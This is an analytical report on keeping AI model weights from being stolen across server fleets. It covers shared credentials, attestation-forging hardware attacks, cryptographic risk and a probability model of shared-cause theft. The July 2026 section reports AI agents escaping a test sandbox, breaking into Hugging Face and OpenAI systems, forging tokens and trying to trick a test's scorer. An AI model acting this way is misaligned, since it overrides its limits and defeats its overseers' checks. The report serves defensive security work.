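Operators usually run their servers in clusters, groups of machines managed by one piece of software, most commonly Kubernetes. A Kubernetes administrator can normally start a program with full access to any machine in the cluster. The administrator can therefore read the weights from any server that lacks confidential computing, which is meant to prevent such access.

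Some fleets have other shared dependencies. In the Beam system, for example, servers pass new weights to one another, so whatever lets a machine join the relay also lets it receive the weights.

### How much inference runs without hardware protection

Nobody appears to have measured how much inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, uses confidential computing. *CloakLM* asserts that most does not, but gives no survey figure. It attributes this to the delay, since the protection adds roughly 10 to 20 per cent to response times. Every participating machine and chip must also support the protection, because a single unprotected one undermines it. The paper proposes a software defence whose appeal depends partly on such gaps.

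The claim is nevertheless plausible. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer confidential computing, but that shows only that customers can buy it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research what would do most for AI security. They ranked confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The specialists would probably not have ranked confidential computing so high if the leading companies already used it everywhere. Some of the study's researchers work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security testing to AI companies, although the ranking came from the specialists.

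In a fleet without attestation, steps 3 and 4 are much weaker. The key-release service cannot check which image a server is running, so it typically releases the key to any machine with the right cloud role. Malware that steals the role's credentials, as the LiteLLM malware tried to do, might then obtain both the encrypted file and the key. The decrypted weights would also be in ordinary memory, where the machine's administrators could read them.

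### How weights differ from mailboxes

Every replica in a weight-serving fleet holds the same weights, so an attacker who copies them from one replica has the full set. Storm-0558, by contrast, left most of the mailboxes it could reach unopened.

Separate keys therefore contain much less of the damage than they did in SolarWinds, where they limited each victim's loss to its own accounts. A thief who decrypts the weights in Frankfurt doesn't need the copy in Virginia. Pattern Labs and Anthropic still advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key. Separate keys help if a thief gets the encrypted file in one region and a key in another, because that key won't decrypt the file, but they do nothing if the thief gets both in the same region.

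Revoking a key also achieves less when the key protects model weights than when it protects email. When Microsoft stopped accepting the stolen key, Storm-0558 kept the messages it had downloaded but lost access to new ones. A thief who has decrypted a model's weights has the whole model and can keep running it even if the owner revokes the keys. The copy loses value only as better models appear.

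Replacing keys can still help if the thief has only the encrypted file. Once the owner destroys the old key, the stolen copy stays unreadable, provided nobody stole the key first and the encryption holds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief may keep such a file for years, hoping to break the encryption later.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, suggest another partial remedy, hiding a mark in the weights so the owner can later show where a copy came from. They found that this takes few resources and is reasonably robust. It might deter a company from selling the stolen model, but it would matter little to a government running it in secret.

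The size of a model's weights helps the owner protect them from theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, whereas a signing key fits in a short text file.

How much protection this gives depends on the route out. An ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second can move a terabyte in about 13 minutes. Brown and colleagues assume a much stricter setting, in which the operator inspects all outgoing traffic and the thief has to hide pieces of the weights inside the model's answers to fake customers. Their formula for the number of days this takes is

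time = compressed size of the weights ÷ (data sent to each user per day × number of fake users × share of the data that can hide something).

If the operator has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the thief each day, a theft that takes *n* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 5 per cent. A theft that takes 90 days then succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. If the thief can shrink the file to a sixteenth of its size, the theft takes under six days and succeeds about 75 per cent of the time.

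That is why Brown and colleagues studied compression. Companies need their compressed models to run quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. The researchers compressed a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to a sixteenth of its size with little loss on a standard knowledge test. Their experiments suggest that larger models may compress even better, though they did not test the whole process on a model of the largest size.

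A fleet-wide credential weakens the protection that a weight file's size gives. An intruder who can enter many servers could take a different slice from each, so that none sends an unusual amount of data. Using the storage role is simpler, because servers fetch the whole encrypted file every time they start and one more download may look routine. A copy to another account in the same cloud might never pass through the operator's own network checks. Size is therefore a strong defence only where the operator controls every route by which data can leave, including from storage.

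### Do the cloud provider's staff count as a threat?

*CloakLM* observes that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral give up physical control of the hardware when they serve models from rented machines. The cloud provider's employees can then reach servers that hold the weights. Critics and defenders of Anthropic have publicly debated whether it must protect its weights from those employees.

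The critics say Anthropic's security policy commits it to resisting corporate espionage teams, which could include people inside its cloud providers. In their example, a senior Amazon executive goes to a server running Claude and reads the weights from its memory or from the connection between its chips. The critics think an ordinary data centre could not stop this, and conclude that Anthropic is breaking its own policy.

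The defenders reply that nearly every cloud customer trusts its provider to some degree and relies on other safeguards, such as guarded buildings, restricted staff access and keys that servers receive only when needed. They add that the same providers host classified work for the US government. The critics answer that Claude mostly runs in the providers' unclassified facilities. Neither side gave technical evidence about how Anthropic's servers are set up.

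Anthropic's closest published statement is its paper with Pattern Labs, which treats a compromise of the cloud provider, or of the model owner's account there, as "in scope within the threat model". According to the paper, having the provider run the key-release service is the most convenient option, but the provider could then bypass the service's policies and decrypt the weights. The paper is a general design guide that leaves each owner to decide whether to trust its provider. It shows that Anthropic takes the threat seriously, but it does not describe how Anthropic serves Claude, so it is not evidence that Anthropic's own servers would withstand such an attack.

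The critics are probably right about physical access. *CloakLM* cites the Hermes attack, which reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording the traffic between a server's main processor and its accelerator. Confidential computing encrypts that traffic, but NVIDIA still says its design does not cover physical attacks. The critics' case is less clear for employees with only software access. Amazon designed its Nitro servers to give its own operators no access to customers' data, and the security company NCC Group reviewed that claim. Whether Anthropic is breaking its policy depends on the policy's exact terms and on safeguards that outsiders cannot inspect.

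A break-in at the provider could matter more than a dishonest employee, because one provider may hold the keys of several AI companies. An intruder with the kind of access Storm-0558 had to a cloud's internal systems might be able to reach all of those companies' key-release services, even if each company had carefully limited what its own administrators could do.

### The July 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face

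In July 2026, OpenAI's models carried out one of the best-documented intrusions into AI infrastructure while the company was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, programs that choose and carry out their own actions, in an environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got out through a flaw in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test.

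The agents uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face that caused the machine processing it to return its environment variables. These contained production credentials, as did those in the pipelines of Codecov's customers. A second flaw let the agents run commands, which they eventually did on 41 machines. In under 13 hours, they went from one of these machines to administrator-level access in more than one cluster.

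The agent moved that quickly largely because clusters shared a credential. Late on 11 July it read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters, and used it to list about 54 destinations. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, drawing on Hugging Face's timeline, reports that several clusters shared this credential and that it gave the agent full control of two of them within one second. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a configuration error gave the credential such broad rights. The 54 destinations are an upper limit on the credential's reach, since listing a cluster does not prove the agent could control it.

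trackr.live counts 136 keys in a single Kubernetes secret, including one for Hugging Face's private network. The agents used that key to connect an outside machine to the network and copy source code. They also obtained signing material from Hugging Face's production systems, forged a token with it, and downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Storm-0558 had used the same method against Microsoft. OpenAI does not say whether the same forged tokens could have opened private models.

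OpenAI's research systems had similar weaknesses. Many research workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design, and in June agents exploited a flaw to turn it into an administrator's token. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July. On 13 July, agents stole the key Artifactory used to sign tokens and forged another administrator's token.

Six days later, agents in a separate test found the signing key the first group had stolen, along with the forging code, in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. They decrypted the key and forged a new token, which Artifactory accepted. They then gained administrator control of a Kubernetes cluster and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets-management service, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool. OpenAI had found an administrator-level compromise of Artifactory on 5 July and rebuilt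 the service before this key was stolen, but the company does not say why the key still worked six days after the theft.

The agents also came close to compromising servers through a shared image. On 9 July they tricked Artifactory into storing their own image under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that then pulled the trusted image by name could have received and run theirs, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A weight-serving fleet that pulled its image from a shared store by name would have the same weakness. However, a key-release service that checked the image's hash would not send the key to a server running the substituted image.

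Neither company reports that anyone took weights. Hugging Face states, in a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with the test, and that the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models. Its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no sign of tampering with public models.

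OpenAI restricted access to the weights of the internal model that had driven most of the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and the later technical report adds that it moved the saved versions to restricted storage and began changing their keys. OpenAI does not mention a suspected theft, so these steps seem intended to stop anyone from running the model. It has not said whether any of the 956 secrets could have given access to stored weights.

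There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing model weights through a secret shared by a whole fleet, and that remains true after the 2026 intrusions at LiteLLM, ConnectWise, Hugging Face and OpenAI.

The July incident is weak evidence that weights are well protected, because the agents were not looking for them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents spent days trying to trick the test's scoring system into accepting cheats. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or customer data, so the agents tested the defences of a research environment, not those of the servers that run its public models.

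## Hardware keys and signature algorithms that every server relies on

The key-release service sends the decryption key to machines with a valid attestation, so anyone who can forge attestations may get the key without breaking into a server. An operator can rotate its own login keys at any time, but the chip maker designs the attestation keys, and every server with that make of processor depends on that design.

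### How a processor proves itself

The chain from the chip maker to the key-release service has five steps.

1. The chip maker gives each processor a secret number that no other chip has.
2. Firmware, the built-in software that starts before the operating system, uses this secret to compute the machine's attestation key.
3. The chip maker issues a certificate for the matching public key. This is a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine processor with a particular identification number, and the signature traces back to the chip maker's own root key.
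4. When a server asks for the key to the weights, the processor signs an attestation that lists the hashes of the software it has started and the version of its firmware.
5. The key-release service checks the attestation against the machine's certificate, the certificate against the chip maker's root key, and the hashes against its list of approved images.

On Intel's processors there is one more link, because the certified key signs a second key, which then signs the attestations.

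*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an extra safeguard in AMD's server chips. Instead of the chip's secret, the firmware receives the result of running that secret through a hash function many times, with fewer repetitions for newer firmware. Hashing a newer value again produces an older one, but nobody can reverse a hash, so an intruder who breaks into old firmware can't compute the key for a newer version. A key-release service can then refuse old firmware and trust the version number in the attestation.

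### Any genuine processor will do

The check in step 5 shows that a genuine processor signed the attestation, but not where the processor is or who owns it. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues pointed out this limitation in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* in June 2025, a few months before anyone published a cheap way to exploit it.

A thief who buys one server of the right make and extracts its attestation key can sign an attestation that lists the approved image's hashes and the thief's own public key. The certificate is genuine, the signature matches and the hashes are on the list. If the policy admits any genuine processor, the service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the thief's public key. The thief still needs the encrypted weights, and usually a cloud role with permission to request the key, but no longer needs a server that runs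 the approved software.

Each chip has its own signing key, but the service that releases the model weights accepts a signature from any chip of that type. The weights are therefore only as safe as the worst-guarded processor of that type anywhere in the world. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) calls this "Break Once, Run Everywhere", since a service checking a signature cannot tell whether the key that made it has leaked.

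### Three attacks through the memory slots

In autumn 2025, researchers showed that such a thief would need very little money. Their three attacks all use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and can watch or alter the traffic. The processor encrypts protected data before writing it to memory, but server chips do this deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker can write known values, record the encrypted results, and use them to look up values that the encryption should hide. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel accepted this weakness so that it could protect more memory. Its earlier design for personal computers had stronger encryption but covered only 512 megabytes, while the server design covers a terabyte.

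WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered the attestation key of an Intel server with older DDR4 memory, using equipment that cost about $1,000. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a board that KU Leuven prices at less than 50 euros. The board makes two memory addresses point to the same location while the machine is running, so an attacker can move encrypted data to where the processor will decrypt it. The researchers could read and change protected memory on Intel servers, and they got AMD processors to produce a valid attestation for a system they had tampered with.

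Neither attack worked on the newer DDR5 memory, as Keysight noted on 22 October 2025. Six days later the Georgia Tech and Purdue group published TEE.fail, an attack that works on DDR5. The group built its interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, although earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. It extracted the certified key from an Intel server with Intel's highest trust status, and could then sign attestations for software that ran without any protection. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the group recovered signing keys from a program running inside the protected area, but not the attestation key. It did so despite a feature AMD had added to hide encrypted memory from a machine's administrators.

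### A borrowed GPU and a shared master key

Accelerators produce their own attestations, so a careful key-release service would require one from the accelerator as well as one from the processor. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's check with an attestation from a GPU in a different computer. The GPU's attestation shows that a genuine GPU is running in protected mode, but the protected system on the main processor has to confirm that this GPU is attached to the machine making the request. Because the researchers had forged the processor's attestation, that confirmation could not be trusted. They ran a chat interface for a language model without protection and still passed both checks. A thief who wants model weights would therefore not need to break the GPU's own security.

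Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential transactions, is the closest test of what happens next. All its validating computers hold the same master key inside Intel's protected memory, and a new computer receives the key after presenting a valid attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain on similar hardware, describes how the WireTap researchers joined Secret's test network with one forged attestation and received the master key. The TEE.fail group instead obtained the master key by reading one computer's private key directly from memory.

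The same key had been at risk before. According to sgx.fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, two processor flaws made public in August 2022 could have exposed it and every private transaction since that version of the network began. Nobody can know for certain whether anyone took the key then.

A fleet that serves one model has the same structure, in which many machines each receive the same secret after attestation. The main difference, which favours the fleet, is that its operator knows roughly which machines should request the secret, whereas Secret Network let strangers' computers join.

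### Forging AMD attestations by software alone

In May 2026 Shen and Qin published an attack on AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors (Milan, from 2021) that needs no interposer. They first used a known flaw in how these chips load firmware to run their own code on the security processor, the part that signs attestations. The chip stopped this code from reading the root secret but not from altering it, and they were able to work out the secret by altering it.

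Anyone with the root secret could compute the key for every firmware version and forge an attestation showing the latest one. AMD's chain of hashes doesn't prevent this, because it protects newer keys only from someone who starts with an older one.

AMD said in April 2026 that no action was necessary, since the attack depends on flaws already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first stage as a legacy attack that firmware updates have blocked since 2021. This is reasonable advice for operators worried about their own servers, but it does little to protect a key-release service, because an attacker with a Milan server can install the old firmware, extract the secret and pose as a fully updated machine. The simplest protection is for the service to stop accepting attestations from Milan chips.

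| Attack | Processors | Equipment | Access | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel third-generation Xeon | About $1,000 | Physical | The key that signs attestations |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Under 50 euros | Physical | Protected memory on Intel, a false attestation on AMD |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Intel's certified machine key; a program's signing keys on AMD |
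| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, 2026 | AMD third-generation EPYC | None | Full administrator control, including firmware | The secret behind all of a chip's attestation keys |

### The chip makers' answer

Intel and AMD responded to the memory attacks by saying they had never promised to stop someone with physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors and maintains that position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any mitigation. Intel also told the researchers that an update could not change the memory encryption in existing chips. After WireTap, the remaining advice was to keep the servers in physically secure places (The Hacker News, 2025).

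Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The objection is strongest for customers who bought confidential computing to protect themselves from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. KU Leuven's researchers think maintenance workers or a government could use the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace.

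*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes six layers of access control at a Google data centre, including armed guards and biometric checks, and argues that several people would have to know about an interposer on a live server. It also notes that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, so only those barriers protect the keys from an insider. Relying on them still seems a good tradeoff for an operator that trusts the building but not every administrator.

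Guards protect only the machines at their own site, but the thief in the earlier example works at home on a server bought for the purpose. The chip makers' answer is therefore sound for a fleet only if the key-release service rejects machines outside the guarded sites.

### Admitting only known machines

An operator that owns its servers can give the key-release service a list of their processors' identification numbers. A thief can't pass this check just by writing a listed number into a forged attestation, because the chip maker's certificate ties each stolen key to the number of the chip it came from. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists as the stricter of two remedies. The other is to check that the machine is in a secure cloud site.

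Lists of machine identification numbers are awkward for a company that rents its servers, because the provider may move its work between machines and may not disclose their numbers. The owner of the machines can instead sign a statement for each one. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's format for these statements, which name the owner of a specific machine. Intel has also released a tool that extracts the identification numbers.

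Sakurai (2026) reported in *TEE Anchor* in September that Intel's attestation software now includes ownership endorsements, but only for Intel chips. Sakurai's alternative works the same way on Intel, AMD and Arm processors, although the Arm test ran on an emulator because no production chips were available. In tests the extra check took about five milliseconds, far less time than loading a large model takes. Tying the processor to a separate security chip takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and adds that chip's own flaws.

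Cloud providers differ in how far they vouch for their own machines. According to the Ritual employee's post, Amazon signs the attestations of its Nitro system and Microsoft adds its own certificate, but Google did not sign the attestations of ordinary protected machines. The employee could run Google's published firmware on a home computer and get an attestation that appeared to come from Google. Rezabek (2026) notes that Google does sign certificates for the virtual security chips in its machines. These certificates are useful evidence of a machine's location, but a key-release service has to check them in addition to the processor's attestation and make sure that both come from the same machine.

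These remedies leave two weaknesses. An insider can still attack a machine that is on the list, a threat Sakurai explicitly leaves to the owner's physical security. The whole fleet also depends on a new secret, the key that signs ownership statements. A thief would need that key and a way to forge attestations, so the operator is better off than before unless the same administrators control both. The owner can also withdraw a statement about a compromised machine without waiting for the chip maker to act.

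Every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks had already restricted membership or did so afterwards. Restricting membership to smaller groups works less well for model weights. Every region holds the same weights, so separate regional membership lists help little unless fewer machines hold the model.

### One algorithm behind all the keys

An attacker might be able to get a private key without access to the chip that stores it. Computing a public key from a private key takes a fraction of a second, but a signature scheme is secure only if working back from the public key is impractical. In RSA, one of the two most common schemes, working back means finding the two large prime numbers whose product is in the public key. The other, ECDSA, relies on the arithmetic of points on an elliptic curve. Anyone who found a shortcut for either scheme could compute the private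 key from any of its public keys, which certificates publish by design.

Intel and AMD machines both sign their attestations with ECDSA, though with different key lengths. An operator that buys both to keep one flaw from exposing its whole fleet therefore still depends on a single algorithm. If someone found a fast way to compute ECDSA private keys from public keys, a thief could compute the key of a machine on the operator's list of known machines and impersonate it without getting past any guards. Login tokens and software releases commonly use ECDSA too, so their signatures could become forgeable at the same time.

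### The 2026 results

In September 2026, engineers twice broke the public record for factoring an RSA number, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020 (PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026). Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September. Both used AI coding agents, which adapted existing free software for graphics chips and ran it on otherwise idle machines.

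This was better engineering of a known method, and it breaks one key at a time. Weis warned that many organisations with data centres full of GPUs can now break 1024-bit keys, so a fleet should have none left, even in old equipment. Modern systems generally use keys of at least 2048 bits. By NIST's security ratings, a 2048-bit key takes about 2³², or four billion, times as much work to break as a 1024-bit key.

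The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, describes a potentially far more serious problem. While testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both told the US government before publishing, and they have withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

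The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that, after a US briefing, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048.

That last point gives little reassurance about attestations, because the machines sign them with ECDSA. The proposed remedy replaces public-key methods, which suggests that the weaknesses are in those methods, but outsiders can't tell whether ECDSA is affected. A weakness also may not make an attack practical. The best known attack on a common 256-bit ECDSA key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and one a thousand times faster would still take about 2¹¹⁸, which is more than anyone can compute. The companies' plans are a better sign of how seriously they take the findings, as both moved up their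 switch to the post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027.

### Moving a fleet to new algorithms

Changing the signature algorithm takes more work than rotating a key, because every program that makes or checks signatures must be updated to support the new algorithm. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures. Signatures under the main signature standard are at least 2,420 bytes long, compared with 64 for the shortest common ECDSA signature, so login tokens may exceed the size that some web servers allow.

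Replacing the key-exchange method is more urgent than replacing the signature algorithm, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and read it later. A forged signature is useful only while some service still accepts the old algorithm. Someone who recorded the key-release service's message to a server and copied the encrypted weights could decrypt both once the public-key method is broken. Changing the method protects future messages, but the operator also has to re-encrypt the weights under a new key, because the old key may be in the recording.

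During a migration to a new signature algorithm, a service that accepts either the old or the new signature is only as secure as the weaker of the two. Requiring both on every message fixes this, but excludes any machine that can't yet produce the new one.

Attestation will probably be the slowest part to move to post-quantum signatures. An operator can update its own login system, release pipeline and key-release service, but only the chip maker can change how a processor signs. New firmware could perhaps compute a post-quantum key from the secret already in the chip, and the chip maker would then have to certify that key for each machine. The first code a processor runs is a harder problem because, as Shen and Qin explain, AMD fixes it permanently at the factory. That code checks the firmware that loads next. If the check relies on a broken signature algorithm, an attacker could pass off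 their own firmware as the chip maker's, and the operator would have to replace the processor.

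## How much risk a shared secret adds: a probability model

Login systems, key-release services, build pipelines, chip designs and signature algorithms can each expose every site that serves a model. How much each one adds to the chance of a theft depends on the number of sites and how hard it is to steal from a single site. Engineers who assess nuclear reactors have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s, and a simple version of their mathematics works for a fleet of model servers.

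### What reactor engineers worked out

A nuclear reactor has spare pumps so that cooling continues if one fails. Suppose each of two pumps has a 1 per cent chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail about once in every 10,000 times they are needed. Real pumps often come from the same factory and rely on the same maintenance crew, so one mistake can disable both. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes".

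The usual way of counting such failures, the beta-factor model, goes back to *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (Fleming, 1974). It assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, β, comes from causes that disable all the similar components together. If β is 10 per cent, the two pumps fail together about 11 times in 10,000, ten of them from a shared cause and one by coincidence. A third pump would barely help, because a shared cause would disable it too. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) describes the beta factor as still the default in industrial safety standards and puts β at roughly 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed equipment.

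The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* sorts the links between components into functional links, such as shared equipment; spatial links, such as a shared room; and human links, such as shared procedures and staff. An operator who spreads a fleet over several countries removes most of the spatial links, but the login system and the administrators are still the same everywhere.

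The beta factor suits a fleet badly because it treats shared risk as a fixed fraction of total risk. If engineers halve each pump's failure rate, the estimated rate of shared failures also halves. But better guards at a data centre don't protect an identity provider's signing key. The aims also differ, since a reactor engineer needs at least one pump to keep working, while the owner of a model needs to prevent even one theft.

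A model that the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published in 1967 separates the risk to each component from the risk that several share. Each component suffers its own random shocks at one rate, and shocks that strike several components arrive separately at another rate. In the simplest version, every shared shock is "lethal", meaning that it disables all the components. Lagos and Ávila show that the rate of first failure is then the shared rate plus the individual rate multiplied by the number of components.

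### The formula for a fleet

A site is any separately guarded location that holds a full copy of the weights, and *N* is the number of sites. Let *p* be the chance that within a year a thief copies the weights from a given site by a route that works only there. Let *c*, the fleet's common-mode exposure, be the chance that within a year a thief copies them through something all the sites share.

The weights stay safe for the year only if the shared route fails, which has probability 1 − *c*, and the thieves also fail at every site. With independent sites, that second probability is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. So

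chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ᴺ.

When the result is small, it is close to *N* × *p* + *c*.

Nobody has measured *p* or *c* for model weights, so the inputs here are illustrative values of 0.1 per cent a year for the site risk and 2 per cent for the shared risk.

| Sites | Site risk only, no shared secret | Site risk 0.1%, shared risk 2% | Site risk cut tenfold | Shared risk cut tenfold |
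|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 11.3% | 3.0% | 9.7% |

With one site, nearly all the risk comes from the shared secret. At about 20 sites, the sites' combined risk overtakes the shared secret's. At 100 sites, the sites' combined risk is 9.5 per cent and the shared secret adds less than two percentage points, so an operator who can fund only one project would do better to secure the sites.

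That advice no longer holds once the site risk has been cut tenfold. The 100-site fleet then has a 3.0 per cent chance of a theft, and two-thirds of that comes from the shared secret. Eliminating the site risk entirely would still leave a 2 per cent chance.

The 2 per cent could come from many sources. A fleet that depended on 40 shared things, each with a 0.05 per cent chance per year of letting a thief reach the weights, would have the same *c*. If the login signing key were one of the 40, protecting it perfectly would remove one-fortieth of *c*.

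Some shared causes expose only part of a fleet. A flaw in the server software, for example, may be exploitable only under certain settings. Lagos and Ávila describe a version of the model for such cases, the binomial failure rate model, in which each shock disables each component with a fixed probability. Suppose a thief has found a flaw that has a 5 per cent chance of working at any given site. Among 100 sites, the thief can expect to enter five, and the chance of entering at least one is 99.4 per cent. With ten sites, that chance is 40 per cent. In a large fleet, then, an unreliable shared flaw is nearly as likely as a master key to let the thief into at least one site.

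This also answers a standard objection to the beta factor. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that the beta factor overstates the danger for groups of more than three or four components, because real events often leave some of them working. But once one site holding the weights is breached, it hardly matters how many others stay secure.

### Counting the shared theft once

Any single site in this example faces a yearly risk of about 2.1 per cent, made up of its own 0.1 per cent and the shared 2 per cent. That figure is correct. The mistake is to treat it as belonging to the site and then combine 100 such sites as if they were independent:

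1 − (1 − 0.021)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 88 per cent.

The correct probability for 100 sites is 11.3 per cent. The wrong calculation treats the one shared secret as if it could be stolen separately at each site. Even with ten sites, it gives 19 per cent instead of 3.0 per cent.

An operator could easily do this by asking each site to assess its own risk, since every site would correctly include the shared login system. Incident records can cause the same error. If one stolen credential opens 30 sites and each site files a report, the records contain 30 incidents. An analyst who divides by the number of sites and assumes independence will then badly overestimate the fleet's risk. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedures require analysts to classify failures that stem from one cause as a single common cause event, partly to avoid this kind of double counting.

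Leaving out the shared secret, perhaps because no site is responsible for it, causes the opposite error. The estimated risk is 9.5 per cent at 100 sites, which is not far off, but 0.1 per cent at one site, which is too low by a factor of 21.

### A hundred tenants or one file

The right and wrong calculations also describe two different fleets. These differ much as the building with a master key differed from the building with 100 locks, except that each site also has its own risk.

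| In one year, 100 sites | 0.1% at each site, plus a shared 2% | 2.1% at each site, all independent |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sites opened | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Chance that at least one opens | 11.3% | 88% |
| Chance that ten or more open | 2.0% | Below 0.01% |

When tenants have separate data, the most important figure is the chance of a mass loss, shown in the bottom row. Insurers face the same danger from storms, and lenders face it from recessions. For this reason, Lindskog and McNeil's *Common Poisson Shock Models* applies the shared-shock model from reliability engineering to insurance and credit losses.

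For identical weights, the middle row matters most, because stealing one copy is enough to get the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a thief could also remove a stolen model's safeguards, and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain its developer. A second theft can do further harm, for example if a company steals a model to sell cheap access and a government later steals it to use for hacking.

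Removing the shared key leaves each site's own risk at 0.1 per cent and lowers the fleet's risk from 11.3 to 9.5 per cent. As with the doors, the middle row therefore does not support sharing secrets.

### Splitting the key by region

Suppose an operator replaces one key-release authority with ten regional ones, each with its own key and staff. Each has a 2 per cent chance a year of letting a thief decrypt the weights, independently of the others. For tenants with separate data, the change is a clear improvement, because a thief who takes over one authority gets a tenth of the data.

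For weights, the split increases the risk. Any of the ten regional authorities can decrypt the whole model, so the chance that a thief compromises at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent, up from 2 per cent before the split. Including the 100 sites' own risk, the total rises from 11.3 to 26 per cent. To break even, each regional authority would need a risk of about 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the original authority's. A smaller authority with fewer administrators might be somewhat safer than a large one, but a tenfold reduction would be hard to achieve for ten teams that each have a tenth of the staff.

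The ten would probably not be independent. If the same administrators could log in to all of them through one identity provider, most of the 2 per cent risk would be common to all ten, and the chance of at least one compromise would lie between 2 and 18 per cent. The split would then raise that chance by less, but only because a single compromise could still expose all ten.

In some designs, devices share a secret key even though no two store the same encrypted copy of it. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes protecting models on phones and other small devices this way. The developer encrypts a model with one key, then encrypts that key separately for each device. A thief who recovered the shared key from any device could decrypt every copy of the model.

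### Splitting the key by model part

A better split is to encrypt half of the weights under one key and half under another, so a thief needs both keys. If different authorities release the two keys, and each has an independent 2 per cent annual risk, the chance of losing both in a year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent. If one authority releases both, the risk is still 2 per cent.

Splitting the file reduces only the risk from the shared route. A replica needs all the weights to answer requests, so a thief who gets into one site and reads its memory finds both halves. At 100 sites, splitting the file lowers the total risk from 11.3 to 9.6 per cent.

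An operator could go further and spread each replica over machines that never hold more than a part. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, analyse this for a network of volunteers who serve a model together without trusting one another. Their model has *S* consecutive parts, with *R* copies of each. The system assigns volunteers' machines to parts at random, and an attacker who controls a fraction *f* of the machines can keep leaving and rejoining under new names. After *T* rounds, the chance that the attacker has held every part at least once is

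[1 − (1 − *f*)ᴿᵀ]ˢ.

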